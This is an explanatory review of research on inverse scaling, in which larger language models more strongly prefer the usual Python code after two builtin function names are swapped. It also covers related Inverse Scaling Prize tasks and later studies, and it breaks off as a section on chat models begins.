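# Inverse scaling on swapped Python identifiers

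## The swapped-function test and how it was built

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Its developers train it by adjusting its parameters to make real text, usually a very large amount of it from the web, as probable as they can. Source code is text too, so the same training produces models that can complete a half-written program. Larger models normally do this better, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers describe it with simple curves relating size to error. On some tasks, however, performance gets worse as models grow in size or training compute, which is called "inverse scaling".

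Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, looked for that exception in Python. The four authors, at the University of Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt University, wanted to know whether models that write code have learned what programs mean or mainly what programs tend to look like. Their test puts one strange line above an ordinary function. The line exchanges the names of two standard functions, and from there on the ordinary way of writing the code is wrong. Every model that they scored by probability favoured the ordinary code anyway, and in some families the larger models favoured it more strongly. ("Size" in the paper covers parameters and training data together, because the developers of a model family usually raise both according to a fixed rule.)

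### Names in Python

A builtin is a function that Python provides without an import. For example, `len` returns the length of a string or list, `print` displays a value, and `open` opens a file. Their names behave like any other name. Python's official *Execution model* describes a name as a label for an object, and an assignment attaches the label to a new object. When a function uses a name that neither it nor any enclosing function defines, the interpreter searches the names of the module (in practice, the file) first and the builtins last. O'Reilly's *Built-in Functions* notes that, as a result, builtin names are not reserved words and an assignment can hide them. A file that assigns something to `len` changes what `len` means in its own code but not in other files.

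Redefining a built-in function can be useful. In Python 2, `print` was a statement with its own syntax. *PEP 3105* (Brandl, 2006) proposed making it a function, partly so that a programmer could replace it throughout a module by defining another function called `print`.

The swap in the test takes one line:

```
len, print = print, len
```

Python evaluates everything to the right of the equals sign before it assigns anything, as LibreTexts' *Tuple Assignment* explains. So the line fetches both original functions, then assigns each to the other's name. Two separate assignments, `len = print` and then `print = len`, would leave both names on the original `print`. The line also has to be at the top level of the file. Inside a function it would crash, because Python treats a name assigned anywhere in a function as local to the whole function, so the right-hand side would read two local variables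 that have no value yet.

Below the swap line, the paper's short example continues with the start of a function:

```
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The quoted string is a docstring, a description that programmers place at the top of a function. Almost anyone would complete the function with `print(len(x))`, the usual body, but after the swap the correct code is `len(print(x))`, the swapped body.

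Suppose `x` is the string "abc". In the swapped body, the inner call `print(x)` runs the original `len` and returns 3, and the outer `len` runs the original `print`, which displays 3, as the docstring specifies. In the usual body, the inner call `len(x)` runs the original `print`, which displays abc and returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The outer `print` then runs the original `len` on `None`, which raises a TypeError because `None` has no length.

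Swapping some functions, such as `any` and `all`, can produce a wrong answer without raising an error. `any` returns True if at least one element of a collection is true, and `all` returns True only if every element is, so a function body written for their usual meanings can still run after the swap.

### Why the swapped body counts as correct

The test relies on alpha-equivalence, the property that consistently renaming a program's identifiers leaves its behaviour unchanged. For example, replacing every `total` in a program with `banana` does not change what it computes. Alpha-equivalence is convenient for building a test automatically because it can be checked from the program text alone, whereas deciding whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing is impossible in general.

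Miceli-Barone and colleagues state the property with a little group theory. Let $x$ be a program and let $f(x)$ be its meaning, that is, the results or actions that follow from running it. Let $g$ be a permutation of all valid identifier names, and let $T(g,x)$ be the program that results from replacing every name in $x$ as $g$ dictates. Then $f$ is invariant under renaming if, for every program and every permutation,

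$$f(T(g,x)) = f(x).$$

Renaming the identifiers in a program before running it does not change the outcome. This invariance is a special case of equivariance, written $S(g,f(x)) = f(T(g,x))$, where a change $T$ to the input produces a matching change $S$ in the output. For renaming, $S$ leaves the output unchanged.

The equation holds only for a whole program, which in many languages must include the standard library. A single function taken from a file is just a fragment. Swapping `len` and `print` only inside `print_len` breaks the function, because the two builtins are defined outside it and keep their original names.

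The swap line fixes this by making each new name refer to the object that the old name referred to, so the renamed fragment does what the original did without the line. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the general recipe. If the permutation $g$ turns the outside names `a_0` and `a_1` into `ga_0` and `ga_1`, the statement `ga_0, ga_1 = a_0, a_1` goes before the fragment. For a $g$ that exchanges `len` and `print`, that statement is `print, len = len, print`, which is the line from the example with its two sides exchanged.

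Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) later used nearly the same device in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They could rename a function's own variables freely, but to rename something defined outside the code shown to the model, they had to add an assignment binding the new name to the original object. They regard this as a less strictly controlled experiment because the added line changes the program's text as well as its names. The same caution applies to the swap test, where a model has to handle an unusual extra statement as well as unusual names.

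The repair can also fail when a program builds code as a string and runs it with `eval`, or looks up functions by name while running (reflection). Suppose a function body contains `eval("len(x)")`. The renaming procedure changes identifiers but not strings, so after the swap this code calls the original `print`, and the supposedly correct body is wrong. No method can detect every such case, and the authors accept the risk because programs rarely reach builtins this way. That seems reasonable, since a few mislabelled examples would hardly affect a result in which the models almost never choose the right body.

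### From GitHub to a thousand test items

Miceli-Barone and colleagues built the test from code that people had written for their own purposes. On 16 December 2022 they downloaded 559 Python repositories from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Each had at least 100 stars (users' marks of approval), was no larger than 200 megabytes, and mentioned the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits reuse with attribution, in its README file. They ran every file through Python's parser to confirm that it was valid code.

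From these files they drew 1,000 functions at random. A function qualified if it stood at the top level of its file, had a docstring and used at least two builtins. For each one, a script picked two of its builtins at random and produced three pieces of text:

- a head, made of the swap line, the function's declaration (with any decorators, which are markers that modify a function) and the docstring;
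- the usual body, which is the original code printed out again from its parsed form;
- the swapped body, which is the same code with the two chosen names exchanged.

The head is the prompt, and the two bodies are the possible answers. This two-choice format follows the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks of this kind.

One item from the dataset begins with `len, open = open, len` and a function `importfile`, which loads a Python file from a given path. Two of the fourteen lines in its usual body use these builtins. One opens the file with `open(path, 'rb')`, and the next uses `len(MAGIC_NUMBER)` to work out how many bytes to read from the start. In the swapped body, the two calls become `len(path, 'rb')` and `open(MAGIC_NUMBER)`.

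The other twelve lines are identical. The second version is the one that works, although it looks like nonsense to someone who skipped the first line of the file.

The model does not have to write anything in this version of the test. The authors compute how probable each body is as a continuation of the head. For a model that predicts one token at a time, that probability is a product over the tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$ of the body:

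$$P(\text{body} \mid \text{head}) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid \text{head}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Since the bodies differ only in the exchanged names, length and style cannot explain much of the gap between their probabilities. The gap also arises at later tokens, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. For example, `'rb'` (the instruction to read a file as raw bytes) is an expected argument after `open(path,` and a very odd one after `len(path,`. A model that does not account for the swap line assigns a lower probability to the correct body at the swapped name, and may well do so again just after it.

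The test covers a small part of Python. It swaps pairs of functions at the top level of a file and ignores methods in classes, which contain a good deal of real code. The authors list both restrictions and think more complex transformations could remove them.

### Does anyone write code like this?

Hardly anyone swaps builtins in practice, and the Python community advises against much milder changes. Pylint's *redefined-builtin / W0622*, a rule in a tool that checks code for likely mistakes, flags any variable or function that takes the name of a builtin. Its documentation warns most strongly against redefinitions at the top level, where the swap line is, because they obscure the builtin's behaviour throughout the file. Astral's *builtin-variable-shadowing (A001)*, a rule in another checker, warns that readers may mistake the variable for the builtin.

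Earlier examples of inverse scaling mostly involved social biases, which larger models pick up more thoroughly from biased text, or very unusual English that people still understand easily. The paper concedes that one could dismiss the unusual English as edge cases with little bearing on practical use, and it offers code as a less artificial test, since popular libraries do redefine default identifiers. It also argues that code is easier to evaluate because a programming language has exact rules, so a script can generate test items and their correct answers, whereas most language tasks need people to judge ambiguous cases.

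The claim about libraries supports less than it seems to, because the paper names no library that swaps two builtins. People do redefine builtins. Cannon (2020), in *Python should warn when a global/local has the same name*, turned down a request for an automatic warning in Python itself because there are sometimes legitimate reasons to do so. Reedy (2013), in *Don't rebind built-in names*, a post to the Python mailing list, describes the legitimate cases as ones where the new function extends the basic meaning of the old one, as when a programmer wraps `print` to change some detail of its output. `print(len(x))` is still correct after such a change, but not after a swap, which replaces the meanings of both functions.

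The argument from exact rules holds up better, as long as we read the test as a probe and not as a forecast of everyday errors. Shen and colleagues similarly describe their own misleading names as stress-test conditions, not estimates of how often such code appears in development.

After a swap line, the correct code is probably also the likelier text, because someone who types that line presumably means to use it. This matters because language models are trained to predict probable text, which need not be working code. If the usual body were likelier despite the swap, a model could write it and still be predicting well. Real files of this kind must be very rare, so the claim about which text is likelier is an inference from what a careful reader would expect, not from measured frequencies.

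Miceli-Barone and colleagues write that human programmers intuitively understand and exploit invariances such as renaming, but they ran no experiments on people, so the test has no human score. A programmer who had time and had been told to watch the first line would probably get nearly every item right, but a hurried one might not. Reedy wrote his post after stumbling over a file in Python's own code base that used `list` as the name of an ordinary variable. Even after he worked out what was going on, the code took a little extra effort to read.

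The closest experiment with programmers is only loosely comparable. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods, with either the original variable names or single letters in their place. For three of the methods, the original names gave no significant advantage, which the researchers attributed to poor or even misleading names. Avidan concluded that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones and can lead to errors in comprehension. So people also rely on names, and sometimes this misleads them. But the swap test includes a line at the top of the code showing which names have been swapped, while these developers had no such line, and the study mainly measured how long they took to understand a method. It therefore provides no human score to compare with a model's, so the swap test measures models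 against the rules of Python and against one another, but not against programmers.

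## Scores from model probabilities: which models got worse with size

The usual body and the swapped body both have minute probabilities, because a model is very unlikely to produce any particular fourteen lines of code word for word, so only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Miceli-Barone and colleagues turned this ratio into a score called classification loss, which they took from the Inverse Scaling Prize. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the report on that contest, defines the loss as the average negative log-probability of the correct option, with the options' probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

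### How the loss works

Write $P_u$ for the probability of the usual body and $P_s$ for that of the swapped body, which is the correct one. After rescaling, the correct body has probability $P_s/(P_s+P_u)$. Now let $d$ be the log-probability of the usual body minus that of the swapped body:

$$d = \ln P_u - \ln P_s.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $P_s$ gives $1/(1+e^d)$, and the negative logarithm of that is the loss on one item:

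$$\text{loss} = \ln(1+e^d).$$

| $d$ | Usual body is more probable by a factor of | Rescaled probability of the correct body | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 (a tie) | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.7% | 5.01 |

Accuracy depends only on which body is more probable. A model with $d=2$ on every item has zero accuracy, and so does a model with $d=5$, although its loss is more than twice as high. Above about $d=3$, the loss is almost equal to $d$.

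Accuracy was zero for all 31 models scored from their probabilities, so no family went from right answers to wrong ones as model size increased. Where performance got worse with size, the larger models preferred the wrong body by a wider margin. McKenzie and colleagues point out the same possibility for the one winning Prize task that used loss instead of accuracy, since loss can get worse when models become more confident in wrong answers.

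A programmer who always took the more probable body would therefore get broken code from every model. The margin would matter if they instead picked between the two bodies at random, in proportion to their probabilities. They would then get the working body about one time in eight at $d=2$ and one time in 150 at $d=5$.

### Results by family

The authors averaged each model's loss over the items, then correlated the logarithm of model size with the logarithm of average loss. A positive correlation means larger models did worse. Pearson's coefficient is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. On logarithmic axes, such a line is a power law, the usual form of scaling curves. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the models by size and by loss, and is 1 when every larger model has a higher loss than every smaller one.

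| Family | Main training | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT (Meta) | mostly English text | 0.125, 0.35, 1.3, 2.7, 6.7, 13 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | web text | 0.35, 1.3, 6.7, 175 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3 plus instruction tuning | 0.35, 1.3, 6.7, 175 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| CodeGen-multi (Salesforce) | English text, then several programming languages | 0.35, 2, 6, 16 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
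| CodeGen-mono (Salesforce) | CodeGen-multi plus more Python | 0.35, 2, 6, 16 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | text, then many separate tasks | 0.08, 0.25, 0.78, 3, 11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | code | 12, 175 | -1.00 | -1.00 |

Larger models clearly did worse in three families, OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, all of which were trained mainly on text. Among the code-trained families, CodeGen was roughly flat, and the larger of the two Codex models did better than the smaller. FLAN-T5 was also trained mainly on text, but its loss went up and down with no clear trend and had large error bars. It also has a different design, in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another scores the answer.

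Although their trend was flat, the code-trained models also preferred the wrong body on every item, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that they did not substantially improve on the text-trained ones. The CodeGen-mono models, which are CodeGen-multi models with extra training on Python alone, did worse than the models they started from. The extra Python training seems to have strengthened the tendency to use `len` and `open` in the normal way more than it taught the models to follow assignments.

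Training on human feedback did not help either. InstructGPT did worse than the base GPT-3 models, so teaching a model to follow requests does not by itself make it follow a reassignment in code. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both started from the larger Codex model, code-davinci-002, and were then trained further on human demonstrations in English. They lost the Codex advantage and did worse than the base GPT-3 model of the same size, 175 billion parameters.

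The paper left these two models out of the correlations, but its summary still says that text-based models exhibit inverse scaling even when they build on code-based ones. The data don't support a claim about scaling, because the two models are the same size. Comparing them can still show that the extra training hurt.

The authors also ran the test on functions that are not builtins. These come from the sampled repositories or from external libraries, and their names are much less standardised than `len` or `print`. To save time and money, the authors tested only the four base GPT-3 models. All four again gave the usual body the higher probability, by a wider margin in the larger models, but the losses were smaller than with builtins.

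The smaller losses for library functions fit the explanation that the preference depends on how often a name appears in its usual role in the training data, because `len` appears far more often than any library function. The losses could also be smaller because the swapped library functions may appear fewer times per body than the swapped builtins, which would leave fewer differences between the two bodies and shrink the gap. The paper gives no counts to check this.

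### How much a handful of models can show

Each average loss is calculated over about a thousand items, so the individual points are fairly precise. The trends are much less certain because each is based on two to six models. The authors list this as a limitation.

The Codex result is the weakest. A straight line passes through any two points, so with two models the correlation is always plus or minus 1 (unless the losses are equal). The -1.00 in the table means only that the larger model had the lower loss, and the authors warn that the improvement may be spurious. The two models may also differ in more than size. The paper compared code-cushman-001 with code-davinci-002, but OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company has withdrawn or plans to withdraw, also includes code-cushman-002 and code-davinci-001. A difference between versions could therefore account for some or all of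 the gain.

With four models, even a perfect trend is modest evidence. If size had no bearing on loss, all 24 orderings of the models would be equally likely. Loss rises steadily with size in one ordering and falls steadily in another, so the chance of a Spearman coefficient of plus or minus 1 is 2 in 24, or about 0.083. The GPT-3 result therefore meets the paper's threshold for marking a trend, a p-value below 0.1, but not the more common 0.05. InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.80 means that one neighbouring pair is out of order, and a third of all orderings have a coefficient at least that far from zero.

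OPT has six models, which makes it easier to rule out a chance trend. A rank coefficient at least as strong as its 0.83, in either direction, would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Pearson's coefficient gives lower probabilities because it also uses the distances between points. Assuming normally distributed scatter, the two-sided probabilities are about 3% for GPT-3, 6% for InstructGPT and 0.5% for OPT.

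The results from the three families also support one another, but less than three independent results would, because InstructGPT is GPT-3 with further training. OPT and GPT-3 come from different companies. Judging only by the order of the scores, the chance that two unrelated families would both rise at least this regularly is about 1 in 800. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence if one picks the two families after seeing the results, but I still think the rise in text-trained models is due to more than luck.

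The contrast with code-trained models is less certain, because the results show only that those models don't clearly get worse with size. CodeGen covers a 46-fold range of sizes and OPT a 104-fold range, up to about the same maximum, so a narrow range probably doesn't explain why CodeGen looks flat. But a moderate trend could easily go undetected with only four models, and a family that was slowly getting worse could easily produce CodeGen-multi's 0.46.

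It is also unclear whether the rise continues in larger models. The OPT runs stopped at 13 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues also evaluated the same family at 30, 66 and 175 billion, and on two of their tasks OPT's accuracy showed signs of recovering at large sizes. OPT might not recover on the swap test, since the base GPT-3 models got steadily worse on it up to 175 billion parameters, but the six models in the paper are not enough to tell.

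### What the loss mixes together

The score covers a whole body, so it adds up the model's preferences at every swapped call, and a mild preference repeated over many calls can look like near-certainty. Suppose a model favours the usual name at odds of 60 to 40, independently at each call. With one swapped call, the correct body gets a rescaled probability of 40% and the loss is 0.92. With ten calls, the odds multiply to about 58 to 1 against the correct body, which gets less than 2%, and the loss is 4.07.

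Real calls are not independent, because a model that has read one swapped call may assign the next one a higher probability. The tokens after a call also affect the score. The total doesn't show whether the model failed to follow the swap from the first call or only at later ones. Functions with many swapped calls also weigh more heavily in the average. This can't by itself create a difference between models, since all of them scored the same bodies, but it makes the size of a loss hard to interpret.

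More seriously, the paper reports no run without the swap line. The loss measures how strongly a model favors the usual body after that line, but not how much the line changed this preference. Larger models generally predict ordinary code better, so they may favor the usual body much more strongly even without the line.

In an invented example, a small model has $d=3$ and a large one has $d=8$ without the swap line. Adding the line lowers $d$ to 2.5 for the small model and 5 for the large one. The loss after the swap line is then 2.58 for the small model and 5.01 for the large one, which is inverse scaling. But the line lowered $d$ by 3 for the large model and by only 0.5 for the small one, so the large model responded much more strongly to it. If the large model had $d=5$ both with and without the line, its loss would still be 5.01 even though the line had no effect, so the published losses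 can't distinguish these two cases.

A control run would separate them, and it might also change how we read the flat CodeGen result. If larger CodeGen models prefer the usual body more strongly when there is no swap, as one would expect, then a flat loss after the swap means that the line affects larger models more. Their stronger starting preference would then be hiding a real improvement with size.

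Deleting the line would not be enough, because any strange first line might make a model less sure of what follows. McKenzie and colleagues had a related problem with a Prize metric that measured how much a change of prompt shifts the log-odds between two answers. If a model family improves faster on one prompt than on the other, the difference grows with size and can look like inverse scaling even though both results improve. They therefore asked entrants who used the metric to run control experiments that ruled out irrelevant differences, such as prompt length.

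A suitable control for the swap test would be `len, print = len, print`, which has the same names and odd form but leaves both functions unchanged, so the usual body is correct. A model that follows the assignment should favour the swapped body more after the real swap than after this line. If both lines shift its preference equally, the model is reacting to the odd form rather than to what the assignment does.

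Without such a control, we can't tell whether the larger text-trained models were worse at using the swap line or had to overcome a stronger tendency to use the identifiers as if they had not been swapped.

### Which runs can still be repeated

OpenAI announced on 20 March 2023 that it would shut down its Codex models on 23 March. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted about a hundred academic papers that had used Codex. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for a temporary extension of access. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues published their paper that July, they could no longer repeat the Codex runs without OpenAI's help, so nobody outside the company could easily check the only hint of improvement with model size.

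OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that the other OpenAI models (the base GPT-3 models, InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) would also close, on 4 January 2024. It offered two new base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to replace the four GPT-3 sizes. Testing those would not have repeated the original runs, and OpenAI later scheduled them for shutdown too, on 28 September 2026.

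By contrast, anyone can download OPT, CodeGen and FLAN-T5. The authors released their dataset and code, and they note that the experiments on these models can run on consumer machines with gaming graphics cards. Other researchers can therefore still check the contrast between a text-trained family and a code-trained one, and run the missing control.

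## The Inverse Scaling Prize and the explanation by strong priors

Several winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize resemble the swap test, whose format comes from the contest. The organisers proposed that larger models learn stronger expectations in training, which are harder for a contradictory prompt to override. This would explain the inverse scaling on all of these tasks.

### The contest

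The contest ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022, as its organisers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, reported in *Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners*. Entrants submitted a dataset of at least 300 examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of results on the GPT-3 models. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds, but only a little over 80 distinct tasks, since entrants could revise a first-round task and submit it again.

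The organisers had offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They awarded eleven third prizes but no second or grand prizes, mainly because many of the tasks did not show convincingly that failure would matter in the real world.

Entrants could test their tasks on GPT-3 while writing them, so a task might have exploited some quirk of that model family. To check for this, McKenzie and colleagues also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Wrong answer keys can also easily produce inverse scaling. For example, a true-or-false quiz with every answer reversed would almost certainly show it. The team therefore had people answer a random sample of at least 50 examples from each winning task, and they agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

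Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a modified version of the Inverse Scaling Prize's evaluation code, and the organisers donated part of the OpenAI credits for their runs. But the swap test is not among the eleven winners. The published dataset cannot have been an entry, because they downloaded the source code for it on 16 December 2022, seven weeks after the contest closed. They thank the organisers in their acknowledgements but don't mention an earlier entry. Their code repository is named `inverse_scaling_prize_code_identifier_swap`, but the name could refer to the format alone.

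### Training against the prompt

A language model predicts the next token using what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and the new information in the prompt. The two usually agree. When they conflict, McKenzie and colleagues suggest, larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt. They call this cause a "strong prior" and attribute the inverse scaling on four of the winning tasks to it.

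Redefine, by Xudong Shen, is the closest of these to the swap test. A typical prompt says "Redefine π as 462" and asks for the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which is correct under the new definition, and 3. Other items tell the model to treat "5+15" as text, so that its first digit is 5 and not the 2 of 20. The curves are somewhat noisy, but in every model family the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but in over half of the families the largest model scored 50% or below.

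McKenzie and colleagues compare the swap test to Redefine and attribute both results to the same cause, since both tasks change the meaning of something very common. Accuracy on the swap test was zero at every model size and only the loss got worse with scale, though they write that accuracy got worse.

That difference from Redefine may arise because a small model that has learned little about π can still answer 4 by copying the first digit of the number it was just given. Copying doesn't help after `len, print = print, len`, where each name appears twice.

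In Memo Trap, the model is told to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". It has to choose "heavy" over the familiar "fonder". Accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families. OPT and Google's PaLM recovered slightly at their largest sizes, but their accuracy still went from above chance to below it.

In the Resisting Correction task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the mistake, and larger ones correct it more often. Although InstructGPT and Anthropic's models trained on human feedback were tuned specifically to follow instructions, their performance declined more with size than that of models without this tuning. InstructGPT also did worse than base GPT-3 on the swap test.

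However, the three tasks do not always move together. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) ran them on Pythia, a family of eight openly available models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested each model at eight points during its training. Accuracy on Memo Trap fell with size and with further training. Accuracy on Redefine showed no clear trend with size, and accuracy on Resisting Correction improved, although the 12-billion model got worse at it late in training. The Pythia models may be too small to show every decline. In Anthropic's family, only the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, started to get worse at Resisting Correction during training. Even so, we cannot predict the shape of the swap test's curve just by classifying it as a "strong prior" task.

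### An easier task inside a harder one

The organisers had earlier explained Redefine differently. When they announced the second-round winners, they used it as the example of a hard task that contains a misleading easier one. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls the easier task a distractor task.

One example is the question "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". A small model can't use the format and answers at random. A medium-sized model has learned that beagles are dogs but doesn't account for the "not", so it reliably answers "dog". A large enough model also handles the negation and answers "pigeon". Accuracy therefore starts near 50%, drops, and then rises again as models get larger, which is called U-shaped scaling.

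In the swap test, the distractor task is to write ordinary Python, and the real task is to write it with two names swapped. No model was at the guessing stage, since even the smallest ones preferred the usual body. A model that improves at ordinary Python but still can't apply the swap line will have a higher loss. The explanation predicts that the loss will fall again once models are large enough to apply the swap line.

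The log-probability gap $d$ from the loss formula shows how the two explanations differ. Let $b$ be a model's preference for the usual body without the swap line, and let $r$ be the amount by which the line reduces it. Then

$$d = b - r.$$

The loss rises with model size as long as $b$ grows faster than $r$, and falls once $r$ grows faster than $b$. The model picks the correct body only when $r$ is larger than $b$. A recovery on the swap test could therefore begin while accuracy is still zero, and the lower loss of the larger Codex model might be an early sign of such a recovery.

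Under both explanations, $b$ should grow with model size, and under the distractor-task explanation, $r$ should eventually catch up. McKenzie and colleagues make no firm prediction for strong priors. They write that models might learn when to pay more attention to the prompt, or that the patterns from training might keep getting stronger. The strong-prior explanation is therefore hard to refute with scaling curves alone, since it is compatible with both continued decline and recovery.

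### What happened at larger scale

Wei and colleagues tested the predicted recovery on PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance followed a U-shaped curve on six of the eleven tasks and improved steadily on one. It kept getting worse on the other four, including Redefine.

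The researchers then added one solved example to each prompt. In a further experiment, the example also included the reasoning. The table shows PaLM's accuracy in per cent on the three tasks described above.

| Task | Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redefine | original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | one example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
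| Redefine | example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Memo Trap | original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | one example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Memo Trap | example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Resisting Correction | original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction | one example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Resisting Correction | example with reasoning | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 |

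With the original prompts, a "U-shaped" curve can show only a partial recovery. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction. Each curve also has only four points, so the whole upturn often comes from a single model.

One solved example made the scaling curves U-shaped or flat on all four tasks where performance had declined with model size. That example was different for each item and drawn at random from the dataset. When Wei and colleagues instead used the same example for every item, performance on Pattern Match Suppression, a task about breaking a repetitive sequence, again got worse with size.

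On Redefine, the example stopped the decline, but performance hardly improved with model size. Adding spelled-out reasoning to the example raised the largest model's score by only about six percentage points, compared with about 17 on Memo Trap. Redefine, the task most like the swap test, was therefore among those this remedy helped least.

In other model families, larger models still did worse when the prompt included examples. McKenzie and colleagues found this on Redefine in DeepMind's Gopher family and on Memo Trap in Anthropic's family. GPT-3.5 also still failed the swap test when given two examples.

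The organisers received GPT-4's results on five contest tasks. It did well on three, including two on which most earlier model families had got worse with size. But on Memo Trap, the only strong-prior task of the five, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so this result can't be placed on a scaling curve. It shows, however, that a much more capable model could still be worse at overriding a memorised phrase.

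### Longer reasoning in 2025

By 2025 developers were also improving models by having them reason at length before answering. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used nine of the contest tasks to test three such models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how much reasoning they asked for and compared each model's accuracy at different reasoning lengths.

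Most of the curves stayed flat or rose. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved as it reasoned longer, while o3 and o4-mini stayed about level. On Memo Trap, the two OpenAI models improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy when it switched from answering directly to reasoning, then held steady as the reasoning grew longer. All three models improved on Resisting Correction.

This is encouraging for the swap test, since a model that reasons first can write down what each name now refers to before it produces any code. But the experiment varied the length of reasoning within each model and did not compare model sizes within a family, so we can't use it to determine whether the original trend with size has disappeared. Reasoning also couldn't be turned off in OpenAI's models, so they have no direct-answer score for comparison.

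Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate, as Gema and colleagues found on new tasks they built. In one, the model had to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant Python code. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect without reasoning to about 80% with extended reasoning.

### Redefined constants and flipped labels

Two later lines of work bear directly on whether larger models are worse at accepting a new meaning, and they reach opposite answers.

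*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea behind Redefine by giving well-known physical constants and units of measure new values and asking models questions that depended on them. Larger models performed worse and were more confident in their wrong answers, much as the text-trained models were on the swap test. The wording of the prompt and the format of the answer affected the results, but neither stopped models from falling back on the memorised values. The problem therefore persisted in models newer than those of 2022, at least for familiar quantities.

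By contrast, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that large models were better than small ones at overriding what they had learned. They showed each model 16 examples per category with the labels reversed, so a positive film review, for instance, was labelled "negative". They then scored its answers to new items against the true labels, so a model that had adopted the reversed labels should score well below 50%.

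Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so the model usually followed the examples. In the formula, $r$ had overtaken $b$, even though larger models presumably start with a stronger preference for the usual labels.

The base GPT-3 models, including the largest, dropped only to about the level of guessing. On the swap test the order was reversed, and text-davinci-002 did worse than the base GPT-3 model of the same size. The ability to adopt reversed labels evidently did not carry over to swapped function names. This may be because the prompt in the label experiment demonstrates the new rule dozens of times, while the swap test states it once and never shows it in use.

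Small models have trouble following reversed labels even with repeated demonstrations. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they followed them about half the time on film reviews, no better than chance. The study also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this is uninformative because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible with two labels.

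Instruction tuning made models worse at following reversed labels, as it had made them worse at Resisting Correction. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. With fully reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to interfere. Tuning had improved its ability to learn from the prompt but had strengthened its priors even more.

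Different training can undo some of this. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so a model has to work out their meaning from the examples. At every size, symbol-tuned models followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned models, although the symbol tuning had included no reversed labels. This suggests that how strongly a model follows the prompt over what it learned earlier depends on the kind of training it gets as well as on its size.

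## Direct answers: chat models in 2023 and programs with swapped operators since

The chat models that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in early 2023 returned text but no probabilities, so outside researchers could not compute a classification loss for them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead asked four of these models a direct question.

### Choosing between two programs

Each prompt contained two complete programs. Both started with the same swap line, function declaration and docstring, but one continued with the usual body and the other with the swapped body. The researchers asked the model "Which program is more likely to be correct?" and told it to reply with the program's number alone. They ran every item twice, once with the programs in each order. They counted a reply as invalid if it had no number or if its first whole number was not 1 or 2.

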